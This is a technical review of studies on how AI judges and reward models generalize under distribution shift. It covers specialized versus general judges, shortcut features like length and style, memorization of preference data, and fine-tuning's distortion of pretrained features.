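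Even equal weights don't give every criterion equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, scored each criterion by how much more probable the judge rated "yes" than "no". Criteria on which the judge was very confident produced larger differences and so counted for more. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that yes/no verdicts count a doubtful judgment on tone as much as a nearly certain one on length.

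Dawes standardized his predictors to prevent such imbalances, but a similar correction reduced accuracy when Fan and colleagues tried it. They used the true labels to rescale the scores so that meeting any criterion added the same amount on average. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling magnified the noise in the least clear-cut criteria. Counting "yes" verdicts instead lowered the share to 31.4% because it produced many ties.

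Fan and colleagues also ran the comparison closest to Dawes's own, training a small network on labeled rankings to choose the weights. They tested two judges with five ways of processing the scores, and learned weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten comparisons. The median gain was 1.0 percentage point and the largest was 5.2. Weights supplied by the benchmark's designers beat equal weights in only four of the ten.

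The true ranking in this test depended only on how many criteria each answer met. With a perfect judge, equal weights would have been correct, so the learned weights could help only by correcting for the judge's errors. Learned weights might help more if people care much more about some criteria than others. But the training and test cases came from the same dataset, so the learned weights were never tested under a distribution shift.

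## Tests of specialized judges against general ones

Since 2024, several research teams have tested specialized and general judges on the same unfamiliar cases. Some well-known results show that the general judge did better on these cases without showing that the specialized judge did better on familiar ones, so they don't establish that the ranking reversed. In others, the judges also differ in size, or only one writes out its reasoning.

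### Four trained judges against GPT-4

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best-known comparisons, though its models are long out of date. It tested four trained judges against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. JudgeLM and PandaLM, with 7 billion parameters each, were trained to compare two answers. The other two had 13 billion parameters each. Prometheus was trained to grade one answer at a time, and Auto-J was trained to do both.

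Each judge came with its own test, which its developers had built in much the same way as its training data. Huang and colleagues ran every judge on all four tests. In three of them, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels. In Prometheus's test, the judge grades answers, and the table gives the correlation between its grades and those in the test.

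| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | .398 |
| PandaLM | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | .417 |
| Auto-J | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | .614 |
| Prometheus, choosing directly | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus, grading each answer | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | .864 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | .636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | .742 |

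Of the four judges, only Prometheus clearly beat GPT-4 on its own test, so only Prometheus can show a clear crossover, beating GPT-4 there and losing to it on another test. On JudgeLM's test, it scored 24.6% to GPT-4's 84.2%. Much of that gap came from the form of the question. When the researchers had Prometheus grade the two answers separately and compared the grades, it scored 54.2%, which closed about half the gap. On Auto-J's test, the same change put it ahead of JudgeLM, PandaLM and GPT-3.5. Prometheus had largely lost the ability to follow an unfamiliar request, but it could still tell good answers from bad ones to some extent.

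GPT-3.5 is in some ways a more informative comparison, because all four trained judges beat it on their own tests. PandaLM fell behind it on the other three tests, but Auto-J stayed ahead on all three tests that compare answers, and beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Auto-J was the larger of the two and was trained on human preferences across many kinds of task. So training on judgments didn't always produce a judge that was good at only one test.

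The comparison with GPT-4 has two confounds. GPT-4 was almost certainly far larger than any of the trained judges, so its better results on unfamiliar tests may reflect size more than generality. It had also labeled the training and test data for JudgeLM and Prometheus. This should have helped it on their tests, yet Prometheus reproduced GPT-4's grades better than a later version of GPT-4 did. GPT-4 also led on the PandaLM and Auto-J tests, which people had labeled.

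Huang and colleagues also tested the four trained judges on cases that none of them had trained on. On MT-Bench conversations with several turns, the trained judges scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, and GPT-4 scored 66.9%. The gap was wider on LLMBar, which includes pairs where the wrong answer is more polished or detailed. On all four sets of such pairs, every trained judge scored below 50%, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, the trained judges scored between 53% and 70%, and GPT-4 scored 93.5%.

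The researchers tested whether the judges could follow a changed standard by prompting them to assess a single quality, such as factual accuracy or safety. On most of these tests, Auto-J and Prometheus did about as well or slightly better with their original prompts, so the new instructions hardly affected them. In one case, the instructions raised Auto-J's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 71.8% to 86.9%, although GPT-4 reached 98.8%.

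Rewriting the prompt had mixed results for the general judges as well. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason before its verdict raised its score on PandaLM's test from 64.4% to 70.0%, but adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4's score on that test from 75.8% to 64.9%. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept their usual format even when asked to reason first.

### The same starting model for both judges

Mahan and colleagues built all their judges on the same Llama model, so the judges did not differ in size. They used that model without further training as the general judge. They trained one group of specialized judges on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 preference pairs about general requests, and another on UltraInteract, which covers math, code and logic. They used RewardBench to test the judges on unfamiliar data.

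The scalar reward model trained on UltraInteract scored about 94% on new UltraInteract pairs, while the untrained model, which serves as the general judge, scored 68.8%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the general judge scored 76.6% and the scalar model did worse than random guessing. By the break-even formula, the general judge would be the better choice once a little under half of the cases came from the unfamiliar source.

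RewardBench's reasoning questions covered a familiar topic for a judge trained on reasoning, but the problems and answers came from different sources than its training data. A score below chance is also hard to explain by thin training coverage alone, because random errors in the weights would usually pull accuracy toward 50%. The lower score suggests that some feature associated with better answers in UltraInteract was associated with worse ones in RewardBench.

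The untrained judge had two advantages besides its lack of specialization. It wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers took a majority vote over 32 of its verdicts. In a trained judge that also reasoned, voting added about five points at most, so voting can't explain a gap of more than 26 points. Reasoning is a more serious confound, because the untrained model's overall RewardBench score fell to 60.6% without it.

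A fairer test of specialization compares the untrained model with trained judges that also write out their reasoning. Mahan and colleagues trained three kinds:

- One imitated those of its own lines of reasoning that had ended in the recorded preference.
- Another, the version described earlier, learned to favor successful reasoning over failed reasoning.
- The last imitated explanations that the model had written after seeing which answer people preferred.

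Training ran in three rounds, each on a new third of UltraInteract. The table gives accuracy after each round, based on a majority vote over 32 verdicts. The untrained model's overall RewardBench score was about 78%.

| Judge | UltraInteract | RewardBench, all categories |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.8 | about 78 |
| Imitates its successful reasoning | 75.0, 79.2, 80.1 | 74.2, 74.5, 72.0 |
| Favors successful over failed reasoning | 86.5, 88.4, 90.2 | 78.0, 79.9, 79.2 |
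| Imitates explanations of the known label | 85.1, 88.6, 90.8 | 68.6, 61.4, 58.2 |

After training, the judge that learned to imitate its own successful reasoning was 11 points better than the untrained model on familiar cases and about 6 points worse on unfamiliar ones. This is some of the cleanest evidence for a crossover, because the two models had the same size, prompt and output format.

The judge trained on explanations lost far more accuracy on RewardBench. Its accuracy there fell with each round, while its accuracy on UltraInteract rose. Writing out reasoning therefore does not by itself protect a judge from distribution shift. However, the researchers trained this judge with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) twenty times as high as the others', and the larger changes to the original model may explain part of the loss.

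The judge trained on both successful and failed reasoning avoided the crossover, scoring slightly higher than the untrained model on RewardBench. Its accuracy on familiar cases was 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for the judge trained on explanations, but it scored 21 points higher on RewardBench. A developer who compared the two only on familiar cases would have chosen the judge that was much worse on unfamiliar ones.

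Its results against the untrained model were also uneven. On RewardBench's reasoning questions it scored 87.2%, more than ten points higher than the untrained model. On the other categories it scored 75.0%, three points lower, so even the best training method slightly reduced performance outside its subject.

Training on UltraFeedback had milder effects. The scalar model scored about 73% to 74% on new UltraFeedback pairs, roughly six points more than the untrained model. A generative reward model that gave its verdict without reasoning did equally well on those pairs, and it beat the scalar model on RewardBench with 78.9%. The untrained model scored 77.8% on RewardBench, so the scalar model was at most about a point ahead of it and may have been behind.

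The better reasoning judge again improved on both UltraFeedback (73.9%) and RewardBench (81.9%). UltraFeedback's requests are closer than UltraInteract's to RewardBench's mixture of chat, safety and reasoning, which probably explains some of the difference in results between the two training sets.

Training the Llama model entirely on reasoning written by GPT-4, a stronger model, did not help either. The trained model scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, both below the untrained model's scores, so this result does not show a specialized judge losing an advantage under distribution shift.

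### A newer matched comparison

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues published a similar comparison, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for every judge. Their training data came from five sources covering general requests, math, science and code, safety, and deliberately misleading answers. They first discarded the 40% of examples that a simple model could most easily predict from surface features of the text. This should have made the trained judges rely less on such features, and so made a crossover less likely.

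For familiar cases, the researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how closely each judge's ranking of the answers matched the recorded one. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, a τ of .5 means a judge puts 75% of pairs in the recorded order. The unfamiliar tests were RM-Bench, which checks whether a judge notices small errors despite differences in style, and PPE Correctness, which has difficult questions with checkable answers. The table lists math separately and averages the scores for the other categories.

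| Test | Scalar reward model | Untrained model | Generative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases, all (τ) | .673 | .497 | .588 |
| Familiar cases, math (τ) | .606 | .398 | .541 |
| RM-Bench, all (%) | 75.7 | 77.8 | 81.3 |
| RM-Bench, math (%) | 71.1 | 85.0 | 90.9 |
| RM-Bench, without math (%) | 77.2 | 75.3 | 78.2 |
| PPE Correctness, all (%) | 65.8 | 67.2 | 64.0 |
| PPE Correctness, math (%) | 76.1 | 89.0 | 85.6 |
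| PPE Correctness, without math (%) | 63.3 | 61.8 | 58.6 |

The scalar reward model beat the untrained judge by a wide margin on familiar cases but trailed it on both unfamiliar tests, which is another crossover. But the overall gaps of 2.1 and 1.4 points are small, and the researchers trained the reward model only once, so another run might have closed them.

Math accounts for the whole reversal. On both unfamiliar tests, the scalar model was about 13 or 14 points behind in math and slightly ahead on the average of everything else. It was almost 11 points ahead at judging whether answers followed precise instructions. Math made up 35% of its training examples. Like Mahan and colleagues' scalar model, it fell behind in a subject it had been trained on, when the problems and answers came from a new source.

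The untrained model had again written out its reasoning. It also saw all the answers to a question together, while the scalar model scored each one separately. Solutions to a math problem are easier to grade when the grader can work through the problem and compare them, so these differences in method may explain much of the gap.

The generative reward model helps separate the two explanations because it has the same form as the untrained model. It scored 3.5 points higher than the untrained model on RM-Bench, mainly because of gains in math and chat, but 3.2 points lower on PPE Correctness, where it was behind in all five categories. The crossover therefore appears on only one of these two unfamiliar tests, and a developer who used just one of them could have reached either conclusion, depending on which they chose.

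Ranking answers better also doesn't guarantee better training. *RRC* (2026) describes a scalar and a generative reward model trained on the same preferences from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative one ranked answers much better, but using its verdicts as numerical scores in reinforcement learning improved results only marginally.

### Harder math problems

The comparisons so far changed the source of the problems and answers all at once. ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, instead arranges math problems by difficulty. The benchmark tests process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than the whole answer.

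In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K, competition problems from MATH, and mostly harder problems from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest mistake in each solution or confirmed that there was none. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed. A judge's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that calls every solution correct scores zero.

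| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B, trained | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompted | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |

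Every judge did worse on the hardest problems than on the easiest, but the score of Skywork's trained checker dropped the most. On GSM8K, it scored almost twice as high as the prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size. But on the two hardest sets, it scored about six or seven points lower than Qwen.

But Skywork built its checker on a Qwen2.5-Math model, not on the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, so the prompted 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model is the closer comparison. The trained checker beat that model on every set, though its lead shrank from 44 points on GSM8K to about 8 on Omni-MATH. Whether Skywork's checker shows a crossover therefore depends on which prompted model it is compared with.

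Part of the decline of Skywork's checker may also come from the cutoff Zheng and colleagues chose. The checker gives each step a number, so they needed a cutoff for calling a step wrong. They used the one that worked best on GSM8K, the easiest set, and kept it for the others. This favored the checker on GSM8K and may have hurt it on the hardest problems, even if its scores still ranked the steps roughly correctly.

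The general models also had the advantage that they could reason about a solution before naming the mistake, and the open models' answers came from a majority vote over eight attempts. Zheng and colleagues partly attribute the general models' better results to this extra reasoning.

Training on human labels worked much better on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on PRM800K, a set of solutions with human-labeled steps. The fine-tuned model beat the prompted version of the same model by more than 30 points on every set. It came within about a point of GPT-4o on MATH and OlympiadBench but trailed it by nine points on Omni-MATH. PRM800K uses problems from MATH, so the hardest sets differed from this judge's training data as well.

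Several of the other trained checkers learned from automatic labels, which rate a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right final answer. These labels become less reliable on hard problems, because solutions more often reach the right answer through faulty steps. Among solutions with correct final answers, experts found mistakes in 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Three checkers trained on automatic labels averaged between 27 and 32 across the four sets, compared with 56.5 for the one trained on human labels.

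Later specialized checkers overtook GPT-4o. According to scores listed in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on about 1.5 million automatically labeled examples, averaged 73.5 and beat GPT-4o on all four sets, by almost 13 points on Omni-MATH. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model trained to reason at length, still beat it on all four sets and averaged 87.9. The 2024 results are therefore evidence about particular checkers and their training, rather than evidence of a lasting limit on specialized judges.

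### Newer answers and unseen questions

Singh and colleagues found that specialized judges did worse on newer models' answers and on unseen questions. These drops alone don't show whether a general judge would have done better, but the full results also include the same models without the specialized training, so readers can compare the trained and untrained versions.

The researchers trained judges from three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three training methods. The math judges were trained on 70,000 pairs. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, shown to the judge in both orders. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows two judges built on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The trained judge learned from older models' answers by comparing successful with unsuccessful judgments.

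| Math test | Trained judge | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models' answers, questions seen in training | 76.6 | 41.0 |
| Older models' answers, unseen questions | 68.6 | 40.8 |
| Newer models' answers, unseen questions | 65.4 | 38.0 |

The trained judge lost 11 points in total but was still 27 points ahead. Every trained judge led its untrained version by at least five points across all the models, training methods and kinds of test, including a second set of experiments with multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

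The untrained scores also show how much of each drop comes from specialization, because untrained judges should lose accuracy too if a shift only makes the cases harder. The next table gives the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, for judges trained on older models' answers and for the same models without training. Both measurements of newer answers use unseen questions.

| Change | Trained judges | Untrained judges |
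|---|---|---|
| Newer answers, math | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Newer answers, multiple choice | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Unseen questions, math | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Unseen questions, multiple choice | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The trained judges' scores fell no more on newer answers than the untrained judges' did. Singh and colleagues present these losses as a failure to generalize to stronger models, but the untrained judges' losses suggest that the newer answers were mostly harder to judge. On unseen questions, the untrained judges lost almost nothing because they had not been trained on any of the questions, while the trained judges lost several points, probably because of their specialization.

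On newer models' math answers, judges trained on older answers still scored 0.3 to 7.6 points lower than judges trained on similar answers. Retraining an aging judge on newer answers would therefore have improved its accuracy, but replacing it with the untrained model would have reduced accuracy.

These results don't rule out a crossover against a stronger general judge. The untrained 8-billion-parameter models were barely better than guessing on the math tests, and Singh and colleagues did not compare the trained judges with a leading general model. The shifts were also mild, since the questions always came from the same collection and answers were always judged on correctness.

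### Crossovers and drops by kind of shift

| Shift | Judges compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From grading one answer to choosing between two | Prometheus and GPT-4 (Huang and colleagues) | Crossover, but the judges differ in size and part of the failure is one of format |
| From one judge's test to others that also compare answers | PandaLM and GPT-3.5 (Huang and colleagues) | Crossover |
| From one judge's test to others that also compare answers | Auto-J and GPT-3.5 (Huang and colleagues) | No crossover |
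| New source, after training on reasoning | Scalar model and its untrained base (Mahan and colleagues) | Large crossover, partly confounded by written reasoning |
| New source, after training on reasoning | Judge imitating its own reasoning and its untrained base (Mahan and colleagues) | Crossover with size and form of output held constant |
| New source, after training on general requests | Scalar model and its untrained base (Mahan and colleagues) | Lead mostly or entirely gone, no clear crossover |
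| New source, after training on five kinds of data | Scalar model and its untrained base (Lee and colleagues) | Small crossover overall, large in math |
| New source, after training on five kinds of data | Generative model and its untrained base (Lee and colleagues) | Crossover on one of two tests |
| Harder problems | Skywork's checker and a general model of the same size (Zheng and colleagues) | Crossover |
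| Harder problems | Skywork's checker and a prompted math model from the family it was built on (Zheng and colleagues) | Larger drop only |
| Newer models' answers | Trained judges and their untrained bases (Singh and colleagues) | Similar drop for both, no crossover |
| Unseen questions from a familiar source | Trained judges and their untrained bases (Singh and colleagues) | Larger drop only |

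## What a reward model learns from narrow preference data

Mahan and colleagues' scalar reward model probably scored below chance on unfamiliar reasoning questions because it relied on a misleading feature. The way reward models are trained makes such mistakes likely.

### How shortcuts lower the loss

A reward model can lower its Bradley–Terry loss by using any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. That feature may be a shortcut, meaning it predicts the preferred answer in the training data but is not what makes that answer better.

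Length is the best-known example. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chosen reply is the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. A model that based its scores only on which reply was longer could lower its average loss from .693 to .677 by scoring the longer one .36 points higher.

The same length rule would do poorly on preferences for harmless answers. The chosen answer is longer in only 43% of pairs in Anthropic Harmless and 34% in RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. On Anthropic Harmless, the rule would produce a loss of .735, worse than giving every answer the same score.

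A shortcut can also get more weight than the feature that matters. Suppose the better answer in every training pair is also longer, and the difference in length is always twice the difference in quality, as the model represents them. The loss then depends only on the weight on quality plus twice the weight on length, so more such pairs can't determine the two weights separately. If both weights start at zero, training makes the weight on length twice as large, because length varies twice as much. Length then accounts for four-fifths of every score gap in the training pairs, so the model scores a worse answer higher if it is longer by the usual amount.

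In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and found that it relied on style. On RM-Bench, the model was right 91.3% of the time when the better answer had the more elaborate style, but only 41.3% of the time when the worse answer did. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 90.3% and 49.8%.

To reduce this reliance, Liu and colleagues made versions of each chosen answer with plainer formatting, wording or tone but the same main content. During training, they measured how much switching to a plainer version changed the score gap, and gave less weight to pairs with large changes. The smaller model's accuracy on the hard pairs rose to 50.0%, which is still no better than guessing, with almost no loss on the easy ones.

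Measuring sensitivity only once, before training, lowered accuracy on the hard pairs to 38.5%. Whether a pair encourages a shortcut seems to depend on what the model has already learned, so developers can't simply filter out such pairs in advance.

### What reward models memorize

A reward model can predict some preferences from patterns in the rest of the data, but it can learn others only by seeing them. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) distinguishes the two with a measure called counterfactual memorization. A pair's score is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to the recorded preference, minus the average for models trained without it. The score is .55 if these averages are 95% and 40%, and zero if both are 95%.

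The researchers estimated these averages by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model 25 times on different parts of the same dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the training sets and missing from five. They always left out all of a person's pairs together so that the models couldn't learn that person's tastes from the person's other choices.

They repeated this for two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with answers from 21 language models. The subset of Community Alignment they used has 137,000 pairs, all with answers from a single language model. They recorded 84 features of each answer, such as length, emotional tone and whether it refused the request. They then trained a small neural network to predict memorization from these features and from information about the users and models.

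The models mainly memorized pairs with a clear winner. People in PRISM had rated each answer from 1 to 100. The models did better on training pairs with larger rating gaps, but on unseen pairs a larger gap hardly helped unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, since a good model would handle clear cases with general rules and memorize the subtle ones. They suggest that the loss encourages this, because a model can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between its scores on pairs it already ranks correctly.

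The PRISM result may partly reflect the training loss, which included the rating gap. But clear preferences were also the strongest predictor in Community Alignment, where the models received no direct information about the strength of a preference.

The reward models also learned patterns that came from how each dataset was made. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language model had written each answer. The reward models learned to favor the style of the language models that people usually liked. When a person had preferred an answer from a less popular model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. This preference is of little use when new models write the answers.

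In Community Alignment, the models memorized more of the preferences of people with at most a secondary education. These people's English and topics were similar to everyone else's, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorized something about that round. These people may also have had different preferences, which would produce the same pattern.

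On unseen pairs, the models relied heavily on length and complexity. When the preferred answer was longer, they could usually identify it without having seen the pair, but they had to memorize cases in which people preferred the shorter answer. The most heavily memorized PRISM pairs often had very brief chosen answers, sometimes a single word. The models also readily favored answers that did what the user asked, but had to memorize cases in which people preferred a refusal. Memorizing these exceptions lowers the training loss without removing the shortcut, so the model still uses it on new pairs.

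An ordinary reward model would probably memorize less, because Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained theirs for three passes over the data. Accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model produced the same patterns. The unseen pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so the study found shortcuts that could fail under distribution shift but did not measure how much accuracy would drop.

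### What carries over to distant tasks

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, an early study of how reward models generalize, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts. They used these to test reward models with up to 30 billion parameters, based on LLaMA, an early open language model.

Some of the shifts were simply large, and the models often generalized well across these. A reward model trained to judge Python programs was right on 84% of questions about American history. Another, trained on easy visual-pattern puzzles described in text, reached 75% accuracy on much harder puzzles.

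Reward models did much worse on other shifts, which were designed to test for particular mistakes. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, a reward model often preferred a disobedient answer if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. It also favored accurate answers when the instructions asked for inaccurate ones. The models had therefore learned something that usually goes along with following instructions, rather than instruction-following itself.

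Much of what the reward models had learned resembled a preference for predictable text. Clymer and colleagues compared the largest reward model with a rule that picks whichever answer is more predictable under the original language model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but with the correct answer on only 66%. It also tended to do badly on the same shifts as the rule, with a correlation of .7.

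Predictability could be a shortcut learned from the preference data, since the rule was right on 67% to 78% of the training examples on average. But the rule's accuracy on a training set correlated only weakly (0.2) with whether the reward model repeated the rule's mistakes. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training picks out features already prominent from pretraining, though they acknowledge that their evidence is weak. If they are right, a general judge built on the same language model could have some of the same biases.

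Larger models did better on the large shifts but not, on average, on the shifts designed to reveal mistakes.

Good performance on familiar cases also did not reliably predict which training method would generalize. For 15 of the hardest shifts, Clymer and colleagues compared fine-tuning, which adjusts the language model, with mass mean shift, which leaves it unchanged. Mass mean shift averages the model's internal activations for good answers and for bad ones, then scores a new answer by its position along the line between the two averages.

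When training and test examples came from the same task, fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy and mass mean shift reached 86%. Under the 15 shifts, fine-tuning beat the predictability rule by 4% and mass mean shift beat it by 12%, measured as a share of the accuracy the model could reach when trained on the test task. The researchers had picked these shifts partly because fine-tuning did poorly on them, which biases the comparison against it. Across all the large shifts, the two methods tied at 7%, but mass mean shift still led 14% to 9% on the shifts designed to reveal mistakes.

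### Damage to pretrained features

Fine-tuning may generalize less well because it changes features that were already useful. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new output layer, and with linear probing followed by fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy over ten distribution shifts in image recognition.

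| Training method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | about 86% | about 69% |

The first two rows show a crossover between models that started from the same network and learned from the same data, so differences in size or training data can't explain it.

Training changes features only for the kinds of input in the training data. Suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and its true value is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained network has a single feature, x₁ + x₂, and the output layer multiplies that feature by a number. In the training data, x₂ is always zero.

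Linear probing only has to find the multiplier. It learns 2, which is correct for every input, including those with a nonzero x₂.

Fine-tuning adjusts the multiplier and the feature together. It can change the feature's weight on x₁ but not on x₂, because x₂ never affects the training loss. If the multiplier starts at zero and the training steps are tiny, the feature ends up as 1.60x₁ + x₂ and the multiplier as 1.25. The output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but undervalues x₂ by more than a third. An input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.5 has a true value of 3 but scores 1.87, so it ranks below an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, whose true value and score are both 2.

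Training the output layer first avoids the problem in this example. The multiplier is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so there is no error to correct and the feature doesn't change. Kumar and colleagues found that this order reduced the changes to the features by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. They also proved for simple linear networks that, with good pretrained features and a large shift, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing throughout training, so stopping fine-tuning early is not a substitute for training the output layer first.

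Fine-tuning did better than linear probing even out-of-distribution when the pretrained features were worse or the shift was small, such as the shift from CIFAR-10 to a new test set built to resemble it.

Reward models meet the conditions for this kind of damage, since developers usually add a randomly initialized output layer to a good pretrained model and train the whole model on narrow data. But Kumar and colleagues tested only image models. A linear probe also differs from a general judge because its output layer still learns from the narrow dataset, so it can pick up shortcuts even though its features stay intact.

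### Weak labels and narrow data

Le and colleagues tested a similar idea on reward models in May 2026. They studied whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels, as it might have to if its answers became too hard for people to judge. They trained a small reward model on a dataset's original labels, then used it to label new pairs from the same dataset. They then trained a larger model on those new labels.

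The experiments used three datasets about helpfulness, three about harmlessness, and two families of language models. Each model was trained on one dataset and tested on all three in the same category. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. All were trained on HelpSteer3 except those in the last row.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
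|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original labels | 74.0 | 63.9 | 53.0 |
| Large, small model's labels | 75.7 | 68.7 | 54.4 |
| Large, small model's labels, with ANCHOR | 77.6 | 71.8 | 61.2 |
| Large, original labels | 79.3 | 73.5 | 61.0 |
| Large, original labels of the test dataset | 79.3 | 77.3 | 72.6 |

The large model outperformed its small teacher on HelpSteer3, but on Anthropic Helpful it was only a few points above chance. Weak labels were not the main reason, since even when trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, the large model was more than 11 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than a model trained on that dataset.

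On average across all the datasets and both model families, models trained on weak labels were only 1.0 point less accurate in-distribution than models trained on original labels. On other datasets, they were on average 6.4 points less accurate than models trained on those datasets' own labels. Training on a different dataset accounted for 5.2 points of this gap, and weak labels for the other 1.2.

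The datasets differ in many ways, so the study can't show which difference hurts performance. Chosen answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People supplied the preferences in both, while GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's.

Le and colleagues suspected that training had pulled the model's features toward those useful on a single dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

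loss = preference loss + λ × (average squared change in the final layer's features for the two answers).

This is like ridge regression toward a target, except that the penalty applies to the features instead of the weights. The frozen copy is needed only during training.

ANCHOR reduced the average gap on other datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points, removing most of the part due to weak labels. The researchers did not test it on models trained on the original labels, so it is unclear how much it could reduce the larger part of the gap, which is not due to weak labels. It also failed in some cases. For example, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful with ANCHOR and 59.4% without it.

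A further test supports the idea that preserving features helps. Le and colleagues froze the trained Llama models and fitted a new linear output layer to HelpSteer3's original labels. The ANCHOR model's features gave higher accuracy than the ordinarily trained model's on all three helpfulness datasets, by 4.9 points on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. Ordinary training had therefore made some useful information harder to extract.

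In the second, they penalized changes to the weights instead of the features. This helped more than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but only about half as much on Anthropic Helpful.

Features should still be able to change somewhat. Of the three values of λ tested, the smallest gave the best or equal-best accuracy in all nine comparisons, so an even smaller penalty might have worked better.

### How the reward is computed

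Two reward models can learn from the same pairs, with the same loss and the same starting model, and still generalize differently. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones, and the change in probability can then serve as a reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

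Here π₀ and π are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, and β is a constant. A model used this way is an implicit reward model, while a scalar reward model with its own output layer is an explicit one.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The reward models were trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on five others. In-distribution, the two types were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. Out-of-distribution, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Across the five shifts, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower.

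Lin and colleagues then tested one change at a time. In one test, the prompts stayed the same but a newer model wrote the answers. In the other, the task changed from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles. The explicit reward model did better in both.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, which rules out one possible explanation for its poor performance, that it must learn both. To score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, the model never needs to make correct answers more than e^(δ/β) times as probable as they were before training. If δ equals β, that is a factor of about 2.7. A model that initially wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore learn to separate correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly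 and still almost never write a correct one.

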